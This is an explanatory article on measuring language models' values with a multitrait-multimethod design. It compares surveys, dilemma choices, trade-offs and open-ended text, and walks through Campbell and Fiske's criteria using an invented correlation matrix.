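# Multitrait-multimethod measurement of language model values

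## Why one test of a model's values is not enough

A multitrait-multimethod study measures several characteristics of the same respondents, each by several methods. Researchers then check whether different methods give similar results for the same characteristic, and whether the results distinguish one characteristic from another. Psychologists have used the design on people since 1959, but researchers began applying it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, only a few years ago. The characteristics of interest here are values, such as security or benevolence. Many researchers now try to measure these in models, often by a single method.

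The choice of method can reverse a result. In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used two methods to rank the values of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They took 16 values, including privacy, truthfulness and care, from documents the two companies publish about how their models should behave. In one method, they asked the models 1,200 direct questions about which of two named values should take precedence. In the other, they had the models choose between two actions in written dilemmas and counted each choice in favour of the values behind the chosen action. Privacy ranked 14th for both models when they were asked directly, but first for both when the ranking was based on their choices in the dilemmas.

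Both rankings are based on many answers, so asking more questions of the same kind would probably not make them agree. The dilemma ranking may be wrong, even though a choice looks more like behaviour than a self-description does. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote the dilemmas, and if it tended to write privacy breaches as flagrant ones, privacy would rank high for reasons that have little to do with the models under test. The ranking from self-descriptions may also be wrong, because the bare word "privacy" may sound minor beside "truthfulness". When two methods disagree about a value, the disagreement alone does not show which method is faulty, and both may be.

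### What researchers mean by a value

The rankings conflict only if privacy should show up in both places, an expectation that is part of the concept of a value. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, differ in importance and serve as guiding principles. He distinguishes them from norms and attitudes, which usually concern particular actions, objects or situations. People judge actions, policies and other people by their values, and they differ in how they rank those values, such as whether they put security above adventure.

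Schwartz also ties values to emotion, but this is hard to apply to a language model, so researchers who study models mostly set it aside. In *Large language model psychometrics*, a systematic review of psychological testing on models, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) use such terms only for systematic patterns in a model's output, without claiming anything about an inner state. In this narrower sense, a value is a general priority that should guide a model's judgments and choices across situations. It can't be measured directly, as a person's height can. Psychologists call such a quantity a construct and infer it from answers and choices that it should influence.

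Chiu and colleagues built their own list of values, but some other researchers who measure models' values use Schwartz's list of ten basic values, which fall into four broader groups.

| Value | Central goal | Broader group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Openness to change and self-enhancement |
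| Achievement | Personal success by social standards | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break norms | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
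| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to oneself | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | Self-transcendence |

Schwartz arranges the ten values in a circle. Neighbours such as power and achievement share a motive, and pursuing one often serves the other. Values on opposite sides conflict, as achievement does with benevolence, because striving for one's own success tends to get in the way of helping others. He reports evidence for this structure in samples from 67 nations. The circle is useful for testing a measure because it predicts which values should go together. For example, conformity and tradition should be closely related. If the same respondents score high on both power and universalism in a survey, that result needs an explanation.

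### Reliability and validity

Psychologists judge a measure by its reliability and its validity. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959), which introduced the design, defines both as agreement between two attempts to measure the same thing. The methods are as similar as possible for reliability and as different as possible for validity, so the distinction is one of degree. Sending a model the same survey question twice tests reliability. Rewording the question moves the test slightly towards validity, and using a different set of questions on the same numbered scale moves it further. Comparing the survey with the model's choices in dilemmas, or with essays it writes freely, is much closer to a test of validity.

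*From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) applies the usual forms of reliability to models. Test-retest reliability is how stable a score is when researchers repeat the same test. Parallel-forms reliability is agreement between versions of a test that mean the same but differ in wording or layout. Internal consistency is agreement among the items of one test. Models can have very high test-retest reliability but low parallel-forms reliability. At a sampling temperature of 0, a model always picks the most probable next word, so its answers are almost perfectly repeatable. But in 2025 experiments that Lin describes, Oh and Demberg reversed many of a model's moral preferences by relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)".

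Poor reliability limits how much validity anyone can demonstrate, because random error weakens every correlation. If a survey has a reliability of 0.40, its correlation with even a perfectly reliable measure cannot exceed the square root of 0.40, about 0.63. If both measures have a reliability of 0.40, the maximum is 0.40. But good reliability does not guarantee validity. Lin gives the example of a clinical thermometer in boiling water, which shows the same maximum reading each time but gives almost no information about the water's temperature.

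Campbell and Fiske distinguished two kinds of validity. Convergent validity is agreement between different methods of measuring the same characteristic. Discriminant validity is evidence that measures of different characteristics do not agree so closely that they seem to measure one thing. Psychologists had long looked for convergent validity but were less familiar with the demand for discriminant validity. Campbell and Fiske illustrated that demand with a test of social intelligence that the psychologist R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936. Three of its subtests correlated between .23 and .31 with one another and between .29 and .48 with subtests of ordinary mental alertness, so it was hard to argue that they measured a separate ability.

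### A score joins a content to a procedure

Every test combines content specific to the trait it is meant to measure with a procedure that could also be used to test other traits. Campbell and Fiske therefore called any test a "trait-method unit". For example, the content of a survey item on security is a description of someone who wants safe surroundings. Its procedure includes the instruction to answer with a number, the direction of the scale, the option labels and the scoring rule. Respondents react to both, and their reaction to the procedure can be as systematic as their reaction to the content.

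Psychologists knew of the problem in several forms before 1959. In 1920 E. L. Thorndike noticed that ratings of teachers' intelligence correlated .63 with ratings of their voice quality, far more than common sense would suggest. He attributed this to a halo effect, in which the rater's general impression of a person influences every specific judgment. Lee Cronbach later described response sets, habits of answering that depend on the form of an item and little on its meaning. Language models have response sets too. Sühr and colleagues, cited by Lin, found that some models agree with both "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert". A model with that habit would appear to hold all ten of Schwartz's values strongly each time it was tested.

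A longer test does not fix this. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that researchers ask many questions about one construct so that the effects of confusing wording in one item, or an accident on one occasion, tend to cancel out in the combined score. But combining answers reduces only the errors that differ from question to question. If a model leans towards the top of the scale on every item, its average score will be as biased with a hundred items as with ten.

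### What half a design leaves open

To separate the effects of a characteristic from those of the method used to measure it, researchers have to vary both. Campbell and Fiske found that their colleagues rarely did this. Most published studies measured either one characteristic by two methods or several characteristics by one method.

A little algebra shows what each fragment lacks. Treat a model's score as the sum of a part V that belongs to the value, a part M that belongs to the method, and random error. Suppose that V and M are unrelated, and that a researcher has scores for many models. When two methods measure one value, the covariance of the scores (a correlation before rescaling) is

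var(V) + cov(M₁, M₂).

A high figure may mean that both methods pick up the value, or that the methods share a quirk. When one method measures two values, the covariance is

cov(V₁, V₂) + var(M),

and a high figure may mean that the values really go together, or only that the same method produced both scores. Neither number can be split without further data. A crossed design supplies them, because it includes pairs in which both the value and the method differ, with covariance cov(V₁, V₂) + cov(M₁, M₂). Subtracting this from the one-value figure removes the overlap between methods. Subtracting it from the one-method figure removes the overlap between values. The sums assume that a method shifts every value alike, which real methods need not do, but they show why the mixed pairs matter.

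Campbell and Fiske gave real examples of both problems. In a 1956 study by G. D. Mayo, classmates' ratings of a person's intelligence correlated .46 with an objective measure of intelligence and .46 with an objective measure of effort. The first correlation alone would have seemed to support the ratings, but the two together showed that the ratings did not distinguish intelligence from effort. In a 1957 study, interviews with 57 people gave a correlation of .64 between attitudes to one's father and attitudes to one's boss, which seemed to confirm a general attitude to authority. But attitude to the boss as measured by interview correlated −.10 with the same attitude as measured by a checklist of descriptive traits.

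Many studies of language models cover only part of a multitrait-multimethod design. The privacy result alone covers one value and two methods. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) does nearly the opposite, measuring many traits by one method. In that study, 50 models answered 45 human questionnaires on personality, values, well-being and other matters, with instructions to return a single integer. If scores on many of those questionnaires rise and fall together across models, the models may differ in some broad disposition or in how they use numbered scales. The study varies the instructions and analyses the meaning of the items to help distinguish between such explanations, but changing the instructions alters the method less than switching from ratings to choices would.

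In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) makes a similar complaint about research on model preferences. He counts five earlier studies that used four families of method, and finds that researchers had checked each family only against itself. One group reported coherent preferences, which were more coherent in larger models. Another found no coherent preferences in 54.2 per cent of its combinations of model and category. The groups had used different models, outcomes and methods, so nobody could say which difference produced the conflict.

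### From psychology to language models

Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske wrote when many psychologists defined a concept by the operation used to measure it. The physicist Percy Bridgman had held that, strictly, two sets of operations define two concepts. On that view, the abstract questions and the dilemmas would measure two different things, both called privacy, and their results would not need to be reconciled. Campbell and Fiske wanted researchers first to show some convergence between distinct operations. They compared using a single measure to looking at the Ames distorted room with one eye through a fixed peephole. The room looks ordinary from there, but countless other shapes would cast the same image, and a second viewpoint rules out most of them. Campbell and Fiske proposed a table of correlations among several traits, each measured by several methods, with four criteria for reading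 it.

Researchers applied the design to language models after they had begun giving the models questionnaires written for humans. In 2022, Miotto, Rossberg and Kleinberg gave GPT-3 a personality inventory and a human values survey. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, noted the inconsistent answers in that study and argued that such scores need formal validation. A model may rate itself as agreeable but not behave agreeably elsewhere. The team therefore built Campbell and Fiske's matrix for 18 models, using personality traits instead of values.

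Others doubt that human tests should be the starting point. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) calls it an ontological error to take a model's score on a human test as strong evidence of a human-like trait. Lin agrees that a questionnaire validated on people does not stay valid when the respondent changes. This objection is more basic than method variance, since two methods could agree perfectly about a model without establishing what they measure. Methods still need to be compared, though, because a test written for models also measures its content through a particular procedure.

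Several proposals from 2026 apply the matrix to models again, but they vary in how different their methods are from each other. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) would compare direct questions with paraphrases and translations. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) correlates a new questionnaire for models with a 44-item human personality inventory, and treats the models' written behaviour as a separate outcome to predict. The matrix of Serapio-García and colleagues also pairs two questionnaires, one with 300 items and one with 44, and in both a model rates statements about itself on a numbered scale. Agreement between two such questionnaires is much closer to the reliability end of Campbell and Fiske's range than agreement between a questionnaire and a choice in a dilemma.

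## Four ways to elicit a value and turn it into a score

Researchers elicit values from language models mainly through surveys, dilemma choices, trade-offs and open-ended text. Security, one of Schwartz's ten values, is a good running example because researchers can apply all four methods to it.

### Surveys

Researchers usually measure Schwartz's values with the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ). Its 21-item version, part of the European Social Survey since 2002, consists of short written portraits of people, three for universalism and two for each of the other nine values. An invented portrait for security might read: "It is important to them to have a safe home. They check every lock before going to bed." The respondent chooses one of six labels, from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". A language model receives the instruction, portrait and labels, and returns one label or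 number.

In *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, Schwartz (2021) explains why he moved to portraits. His earlier survey asked people to rate abstract terms such as "equality" and "wealth", which assumes that they have put their values into abstract words and can report them accurately. With a portrait, they only have to recognise someone like themselves. For a language model, portraits replace one difficulty with another, because a model has no home, for example, and no obvious basis for comparing itself with someone who locks theirs.

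GESIS, a German social science institute that documents the survey, explains how to score it. In the European version a 1 means "very much like me", so researchers first reverse the ratings to make higher scores mean greater importance. They then average the ratings for each value. If a model's reversed ratings are 5 for the portrait about living in secure surroundings and 4 for the one about a state strong enough to defend its citizens, its raw score for security is 4.5. Finally, researchers subtract the respondent's mean rating over all 21 items, which is called centring. If that mean is 4.0, the centred score is +0.5.

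Centring corrects for differences in how respondents use the scale. A second model that scored 5.5 on security and averaged 5.5 over the whole survey would have a centred security score of 0, because it rates security no higher than its average. GESIS recommends centred scores for comparing priorities and for correlating values with other variables, but raw scores for studying how the values relate to one another.

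The choice affects discriminant validity because centring subtracts a respondent's mean from each of their scores, so raising one value's score lowers others. If ten values carry equal weight and have equal variance, the average correlation between two centred scores is exactly −1/9, whatever the respondents are like. Some of the apparent separation between values may therefore come from the subtraction.

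Centring does not remove a preference for whichever label comes first. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) address this by giving each portrait twice, once with the labels running from high to low and once from low to high, and averaging the two answers. A model that always picks the first label then gets 6 and 1 on every portrait, which average to 3.5, so its centred profile is all zeros. This cancels the bias but leaves no information about the model's values. A model that gave every portrait the same middling rating in both orders would have the same profile, so the results for each order are worth reporting separately as well.

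Even a score of 3.5 leans towards endorsement, because four of the six labels express some degree of likeness and only two deny it. Schwartz made the scale lopsided because people in pretests used the positive side more. A model that answered at random would therefore appear to endorse every value mildly. Two portraits are also few for measuring one value. In human samples, Schwartz reports an average internal consistency of only .57 for the 21-item version and .64 for a 40-item version. Song and colleagues also worry that the portraits describe their values so openly that a model can tell what each one is for and give the socially desirable answer.

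One way to stop a model rating everything highly is to make it rank. In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) have models rank 140 moral statements by priority. A program then divides the ranking into nine columns of fixed sizes, with 8 statements in the highest column, 28 in the middle one and 8 in the lowest. Each statement has one primary label from a longer list of 19 Schwartz values, so a researcher could score security by averaging the column positions of the statements labelled security. Ranking comes closer to a trade-off than rating does, because a model can move one statement up only by moving others down. But the model must return each of the 140 identifiers exactly once, and the ranking doesn't measure how strongly the model endorses the list as a whole.

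### Dilemma choices

A dilemma does not have to name any value. LitmusValues, the procedure Chiu and colleagues used for their dilemma ranking, gives the model three sentences that set out a background, a conflict and a question. An invented example for security is: "You control the doors of a student residence. Thieves broke into two rooms this month, but the residents want the night locks off so that friends can come and go. Should you turn the locks off?" The model has to answer "Action 1" to turn them off or "Action 2" to leave them on.

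In LitmusValues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also wrote the dilemmas, lists the values that support each action in its own words. For the locked doors it might write "resident safety", and for the open ones "personal freedom". It then sorts each phrase into one of 16 value classes. The class nearest to security is Protection, which covers preventing harm, mitigating risks and ensuring security.

Chiu and colleagues checked the labels on 150 of the 3,000 dilemmas in their AIRiskDilemmas collection. Two human annotators rated how far each value supported its action, from 1 (strongly opposes) to 5 (strongly supports). The mean rating was 4.25, and the annotators' weighted kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) was 0.61. These ratings are good evidence that the listed values fit the actions, but they cannot show whether Claude left out a value.

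Each choice then counts as a match between values. If the model keeps the doors locked, Protection beats Freedom. To turn thousands of matches into one number per value, LitmusValues uses Elo ratings, a system devised for chess players. In the standard version all competitors start equal, and the probability that A beats B depends on the difference between their ratings R:

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

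After the match, A's rating changes by K(S_A − E_A), where S_A is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how large the changes can be. With K at 32, a common choice in chess, a win earns 16 points against an equal opponent, about 24 against one rated 200 points higher, and about 8 against one rated 200 points lower. A value therefore gains more from beating values that the model usually favours. LitmusValues ranks the 16 values by their final ratings.

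The weak point is the step from actions to values, because most actions have several labels. In one of the dilemmas, an AI system must decide whether to play down the risks of another system so that a healthcare service can continue. Claude labelled playing them down with Care and Protection, and reporting them accurately with Protection, Professionalism and Truthfulness. Both actions have the Protection label, so neither choice is much evidence about that value. Values that often support the same actions also win together, so their ratings will tend to rise together even if the model is responding to only one of them.

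The ratings also don't reflect the size of the stakes, so a win for Protection counts the same whether the danger is a stolen bicycle or a fire. Because standard Elo updates the ratings one match at a time, processing the same matches in a different order can slightly change the result.

Another problem is that "Action 1" always means doing what the question proposes, so a model that tends to choose the first label, or to leave things alone, will favour whichever values usually go with that answer. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) guards against a preference for position by showing every pair of options in both orders and calling a choice stable only if it stays the same after the swap. This doubles the number of questions but may be worth the expense. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), which reviews the evidence on such biases, cites an experiment in which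 swapping positions did slightly better than repeating the question at the same cost.

### Trade-offs

Trade-offs are meant to show how much more one thing matters to a model than another. Hung used three kinds of score for this. His 15 outcomes concerned a model's own welfare, such as shutdown or the loss of memory between conversations, but the same procedures could apply to security.

The first score is a utility. The model chooses between two described states of the world, such as "a town has ten fewer burglaries next year" and "the town library opens on Sundays", and does the same for many other pairs. A Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, then converts the choices into a scale. It assumes that the utility of each outcome varies from one choice to the next around a mean μ, with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

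P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If both variances are 1, a gap of 1 between the means predicts that the model will choose x 76 per cent of the time, and a gap of 2 predicts 92 per cent. A computer searches for the means that make the observed choices most probable. Only the gaps have meaning, since adding the same amount to every utility changes no prediction.

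Unlike standard Elo, this fit uses all the choices at once, so their order has no effect. But if a model always prefers x to y, a larger gap between their utilities may always fit better, so the researcher has to impose a limit. The fit also returns utilities for a model whose choices are circular (A over B, B over C and C over A), so the researcher has to check how well the utilities predict the choices. Because the utilities are for outcomes, a researcher who wants a score for security must still decide which outcomes represent it, much as Claude decided which actions represented Protection.

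The second score is a switch point. The model is told to collect as many points as possible, but the option with the most points also has a stated cost. The researcher raises the cost until the model stops taking that option. In an invented version for security, the cost could be a family's risk of a break-in, on a ramp from 1 (negligible) to 5 (almost certain). Hung used one ramp with numbers and another with verbal descriptions, and estimated the switch point by the Spearman–Kärber method. This multiplies the share of trials in which the model switches between two neighbouring levels by their midpoint, and adds up the results. Suppose the model gives up the points in no trials at level 1, in 20 per cent at level 2, in 60 per cent at level 3 and in all of them at level 4. The switch point is

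0.2 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 2.5 + 0.4 × 3.5 = 2.7.

A low switch point here means that security matters a lot, so the researcher has to reverse the sign before comparing it with a survey score. Such reversals are easy to get wrong. Hung had to write the favourable version of his verbal ramp himself, because the source described only unfavourable outcomes, and he could not fully rule out that he had reversed its direction by mistake. If a model never gives up the points, its switch point is either above the top of the ramp or does not exist. Hung chose Spearman–Kärber partly because the alternative, fitting a logistic curve, gives no answer in such cases. Models may also value points differently, so two models that value security equally could switch at different levels.

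The third score is an exchange rate, which the researcher asks for directly: "How many hours of library opening would you give up to prevent one burglary?" Hung takes the logarithm of the model's answer, so that rates of 10 and 1/10 are equally far from an even exchange. This is the most direct of the three procedures, but it also failed most visibly. Only 71.9 per cent of the answers were usable, compared with 92.3 per cent for the verbal ramp. Claude Opus 4.8 answered exactly zero on every item that could be scored, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so on 96 per cent of them. Zero has no logarithm, and identical answers cannot be used to rank anything. It is also unclear whether a model that answers zero considers one outcome worthless beside the other or is declining to trade one for the other.

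Researchers can also derive exchange rates from fitted utilities, without asking the model for a number. If preventing one burglary adds 0.3 to utility and keeping a library open for an hour adds 0.1, the rate is three library hours per burglary prevented. This assumes that utility rises linearly over that range.

Utilities, switch points and log rates have different units, so Hung standardised the scores for each combination of model and method by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Like centring in a survey, this keeps the pattern across outcomes but discards the overall level, so the standardised scores cannot show whether one model is more willing than another to accept bad outcomes in general.

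### Open-ended text

In the first three methods, the researcher fixes the possible answers, or at least their form. The fourth method, open-ended text, has no such restriction. A user might ask, "My sister has moved into a ground-floor flat with a broken window lock. What should I tell her?" If the model advises her to get the lock replaced today and to sleep elsewhere until then, most readers would say the answer expresses the value of security. A scorer has to make that judgment for every answer and every value.

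Human raters can score free answers, but they are slow. Chetvergov and colleagues requested about 180,000 free answers from 35 model versions. Three annotators labeled each of 200 answers from this set, and the researchers used the majority judgment as a reference for checking automatic scorers. The annotators agreed only moderately, so the reference was uncertain.

Classifiers, which are smaller programs trained on texts that people have already labelled, can process the rest. One classifier in STONIC, a version of the language-processing network DeBERTa, estimates whether a value is present in a text. But a value can be present in a text that opposes it, as security is in an answer that calls window locks a waste of money. For this reason, other scorers, including FULCRA, give each value a positive or negative score.

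A more elaborate procedure uses two language models. In *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use one as a parser to extract short statements that express values. It might extract "a home should be safe before anyone sleeps in it" from the advice about the flat. The second model, ValueLlama, then classifies whether each statement is relevant to a value, and whether it supports or opposes it. In a simple scoring scheme, support would count as +1, opposition as −1 and irrelevance as 0, and the average over all the statements would be the tested model's score for security.

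Ye and colleagues reported that ValueLlama agreed with psychologists' judgments about 90 per cent of the time on values that were not in its training data. But errors accumulate across the steps. According to figures that Chetvergov and colleagues collected from earlier work, trained annotators accepted just over 85 per cent of the parser's statements, and ValueLlama was right about relevance 90 per cent of the time and about direction 91.5 per cent of the time. If the errors were independent, all three steps would be correct for only about 70 per cent of the statements. Averaging over many answers would not remove a consistent bias, such as a tendency to classify caution as security.

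A general-purpose language model can also act as a judge, with no special training. The researcher gives it the text and a list of definitions and asks which values the text expresses. Claude labelled the actions in LitmusValues in much the same way. Judges are convenient, and a researcher can change the list of values by editing the instructions. But the score depends on how the judge interprets those values, and the judge may have learned associations similar to those of the model it is judging.

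Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) raise a deeper objection to all these scorers in *Value Portrait*. They argue that the scorers capture the values readers perceive in a text, which may differ from the values of people who would agree with it. They asked people how similar sample texts from two labelled collections, ValueNet and FULCRA, were to their own thoughts. Agreement with a text was associated with holding the value on its label for only 5 per cent of the ValueNet texts and 10 per cent of the FULCRA texts.

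This result does not show that the other labels misdescribed the texts. Telling the sister to fix the lock is advice about security, but nearly everyone would give it, so agreeing with it would hardly distinguish people who care about security from those who do not. Researchers have to decide whether to label a text by the value it is about or by the value that agreeing with it indicates.

### Prewritten answers with values checked on people

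Han and colleagues built Value Portrait to avoid using a scorer. They collected 104 real queries from conversations with chatbots, the advice column Dear Abby and a Reddit forum about personal conflicts. They first asked GPT-4o for answers that expressed particular values, but only 11.25 per cent of these matched the intended value. They then asked it to answer each query from five different perspectives, which produced 520 answers.

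About 46 people from a pool of 681 then rated each answer for how similar it was to their own thoughts, using the same six-point scale as the PVQ. Participants also completed the 21-item PVQ. If people who scored higher on security also identified more with a certain answer, that answer counted as an item for security. Han and colleagues required a correlation stronger than 0.3 and statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. They found 549 such correlations between answers and values, positive and negative, and used the positive ones to score models.

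Some of the links are probably accidental. With 5,200 combinations of answer and value and 46 raters each, around 220 would pass this test by chance even if none of the answers were related to any of the values. But when Song and colleagues derived the labels from four fifths of the participants and tested them on the remaining fifth, people identified more with the answers whose labels matched their own survey profiles. This suggests that the labels as a whole carry information, but it is weaker evidence for the label of any single answer.

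A model can be scored on these items in two quite different ways. Han and colleagues ask it to rate how similar each answer is to its own thoughts. They use three wordings with the labels in both orders, average the six ratings, and centre the result. This is still a survey, with realistic items in place of portraits. Song and colleagues instead give the model only the query and calculate how probable it would be to write each of the prewritten answers. The score for a value c is

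score(c) = (1/|S_c|) Σ_s (1/|R_{c,s}|) Σ_r log P(r | s).

S_c is the set of queries with at least one answer labelled c, R_{c,s} is the set of those answers for query s, and P(r | s) is the probability of answer r given the query. The formula averages the log-probabilities of the security answers to each query and then averages over queries, so a query with several security answers counts no more than a query with one.

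With log-probability scoring, no scorer has to interpret the model's text, and there are no option labels to bias the model. But a log-probability also reflects features of an answer that have nothing to do with values, most clearly its length. An answer's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An answer of 60 tokens averaging −0.8 per token scores −48, while one of 40 tokens averaging −1.0 scores −40, so the shorter answer scores higher on the sum even though its average is lower. Song and colleagues use the sum and report the average as a check.

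The queries also differ in how predictable their answers are, and the formula does not subtract this difference. If the security answers belonged to queries on unusual subjects, security would score low for that reason alone. A model could also be very likely to advise the sister to fix the lock but unlikely to use the exact words of the prewritten answer. To check that the prewritten answers were at least plausible, Song and colleagues had each model write ten answers to every query, then ranked these together with the five prewritten ones by probability. The best prewritten answer had a median rank of 4. Finally, the procedure requires token probabilities, which companies rarely provide for their commercial models, so the study covered eight open models.

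### What makes two methods independent

Two methods are independent if whatever distorts the scores of one is unrelated to whatever distorts the scores of the other, so that cov(M₁, M₂) is zero in the notation used earlier. Researchers can attribute agreement between the methods to the value only if the methods are independent. A difference in name or appearance doesn't make them so. Hung, for example, asked models to choose between two outcomes and, separately, to predict which they would choose, but a model may do little more to answer the second question than answer the first.

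The parts that two methods share are often far from obvious, because they enter when someone writes, labels or scores the items.

| Shared part | Example | How it can affect both scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer format | The PVQ and the ratings of Han and colleagues use the same six-point scale | A habit of choosing high numbers raises both |
| Situations | Chetvergov and colleagues use the same situations for ratings, choices and free text | One badly written situation distorts all three |
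| Item-writing model | Both LitmusValues and STONIC use dilemmas that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote | Claude's idea of a serious danger enters both |
| Value labels | The labels in Value Portrait come from correlations with the PVQ | Faults in the PVQ carry over to the new items |
| Scorer | In STONIC's main analysis, ValueLlama scores both the prewritten options and the free answers | A misreading of security recurs in both |
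| Arithmetic | Researchers centre or standardise the scores from both methods | Both sets of values show negative correlations that the arithmetic created |
| Missing answers | Researchers drop refusals under both methods | Both profiles omit the subjects that the model avoids |

A researcher can easily avoid some of these by having different models write the items for the two methods, or by using a scorer that did not help label the dilemmas. Others are harder to avoid, because any two methods meant to measure security need some common definition of it.

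Making methods as different as possible may also change the content they measure. The two security portraits in the PVQ describe someone who wants to live in secure surroundings and someone who wants a strong state, whereas Protection in LitmusValues mostly concerns an AI system preventing harm to others. A model could reasonably put the safety of others first while showing no concern for its own surroundings, and its two scores would differ even if both methods worked perfectly. Reusing the same situations, as Chetvergov and colleagues do, keeps the content constant but lets any fault in the situations affect every method. New situations avoid these shared faults, but a low correlation could then be due to the new content. A study that included both kinds of comparison could begin to show whether a low correlation comes from the content or the method.

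## How to read the matrix

The multitrait-multimethod matrix is a table of the correlations between every pair of score sets, where each set contains all the models' scores for one value measured by one method. The example below uses invented numbers for 60 models. Each model has scores for security, benevolence and universalism from a survey, dilemma choices and open-ended text, which makes nine sets of scores.

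| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 Survey: security | (.88) | | | | | | | | |
| 2 Survey: benevolence | .39 | (.80) | | | | | | | |
| 3 Survey: universalism | .32 | .73 | (.85) | | | | | | |
| 4 Dilemmas: security | **.60** | .11 | .08 | (.75) | | | | | |
| 5 Dilemmas: benevolence | .13 | **.39** | .46 | .23 | (.65) | | | | |
| 6 Dilemmas: universalism | .08 | .40 | **.53** | .18 | .55 | (.70) | | | |
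| 7 Text: security | **.56** | .10 | .08 | **.53** | .11 | .07 | (.72) | | |
| 8 Text: benevolence | .11 | **.33** | .39 | .10 | **.36** | .37 | .30 | (.66) | |
| 9 Text: universalism | .08 | .37 | **.49** | .07 | .40 | **.46** | .25 | .56 | (.70) |

Each entry belongs to one of four regions, depending on whether its row and column share a value, a method, both or neither.

| Region | Original term | Entries | Range here |
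| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same value, same method | Reliability diagonal | 9, in brackets | .65 to .88 |
| Same value, different methods | Validity diagonal | 9, in bold | .33 to .60 |
| Different values, same method | Heterotrait-monomethod triangle | 9 | .18 to .73 |
| Different values, different methods | Heterotrait-heteromethod triangle | 18 | .07 to .46 |

### The four criteria

Campbell and Fiske start with convergent validity, which requires correlations between different methods of measuring the same value to be significantly above zero and large enough to be worth pursuing. They give no figure for "large enough". With 60 models, a correlation has to exceed about .25 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, so all nine bold entries are significant. Convergence looks weaker for benevolence (.33 to .39) than for security (.53 to .60), but a study that applied only this test could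 still report that the three methods agree about benevolence.

The other three criteria concern discriminant validity. One is that scores for the same value from two methods should correlate more highly with each other than either does with the other method's scores for a different value. Security scores from the survey and the dilemmas correlate .60. Survey security correlates .13 and .08 with the other values in the dilemmas, and dilemma security correlates .11 and .08 with the other values in the survey, so security easily meets this criterion.

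Benevolence fails this requirement because its survey and dilemma scores correlate .39, while its dilemma scores correlate .46 with the survey scores for universalism. Survey scores for universalism therefore predict which models favour benevolence in dilemmas better than survey scores for benevolence do. The same happens with the other two pairs of methods. Campbell and Fiske admitted that the requirement might seem too obvious to state, but they found that published measures often failed it, sometimes despite substantial validity correlations.

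A stricter criterion is that measurements of the same value by different methods should correlate more highly than measurements of different values by the same method. Security passes again, since its lowest correlation between methods (.53) is above its highest correlation with another value within a method (.39). Benevolence fails badly because it correlates .73 with universalism in the survey. Universalism also fails, although it passed the previous test. Campbell and Fiske thought that failing this criterion was probably typical of research on individual differences.

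Finally, the values should be related to each other in the same pattern whichever methods measure them. Here benevolence and universalism always have the highest correlation, security and benevolence come next, and security and universalism have the lowest. Benevolence and universalism are also neighbours in Schwartz's circle, so they should correlate strongly. But three values give only three correlations to put in order each time, compared with 45 for ten values, so a consistent order is modest evidence. The pattern suggests that these models really differ in concern for others, but not that the methods can distinguish benevolence (concern for people close to oneself) from universalism (concern for everyone).

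The security measure has passed the test of distinctness only against the two other values in the matrix. Campbell and Fiske point out that nobody can show that a measure is distinct from every other trait. Conformity and tradition, which are in the same broader group as security, would be a harder test.

### Detecting method variance

Campbell and Fiske detect method variance by comparing how strongly two traits correlate when measured by the same method and when measured by different methods. In a matrix they invented, traits A and B correlate .51 when the first method measures both, but .22 when the first method measures A and the second measures B. Because the traits are the same in both cases, the difference of .29 suggests method variance, provided that the tests are about equally reliable.

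In the notation used earlier, and treating these correlations as covariances of standardised scores, this difference corresponds to

var(M₁) − cov(M₁, M₂).

It therefore leaves out any bias that the two methods share. If they share some, it understates how much the method contributes.

The same comparison can be made for the invented panel of models. Security and benevolence correlate .39 when the survey measures both and .23 when the dilemmas measure both, but only .13 or .11 when each method measures one of them, depending on which measures which. The survey method seems to affect the scores more than the dilemma method does.

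### Why the test is relative

A bias shared by two methods can raise all the correlations between them, including those for the same value. If a shared habit of answering raised every correlation between the survey and the dilemmas by .10, the correlation for benevolence would rise from .39 to .49, which looks like better convergence. But the correlation between benevolence in the dilemmas and universalism in the survey would also rise, from .46 to .56, so benevolence would still fail the comparison by .07. Campbell and Fiske therefore say that in practice researchers can probably hope only for evidence of "relative validity", meaning variance specific to a trait beyond whatever the methods share.

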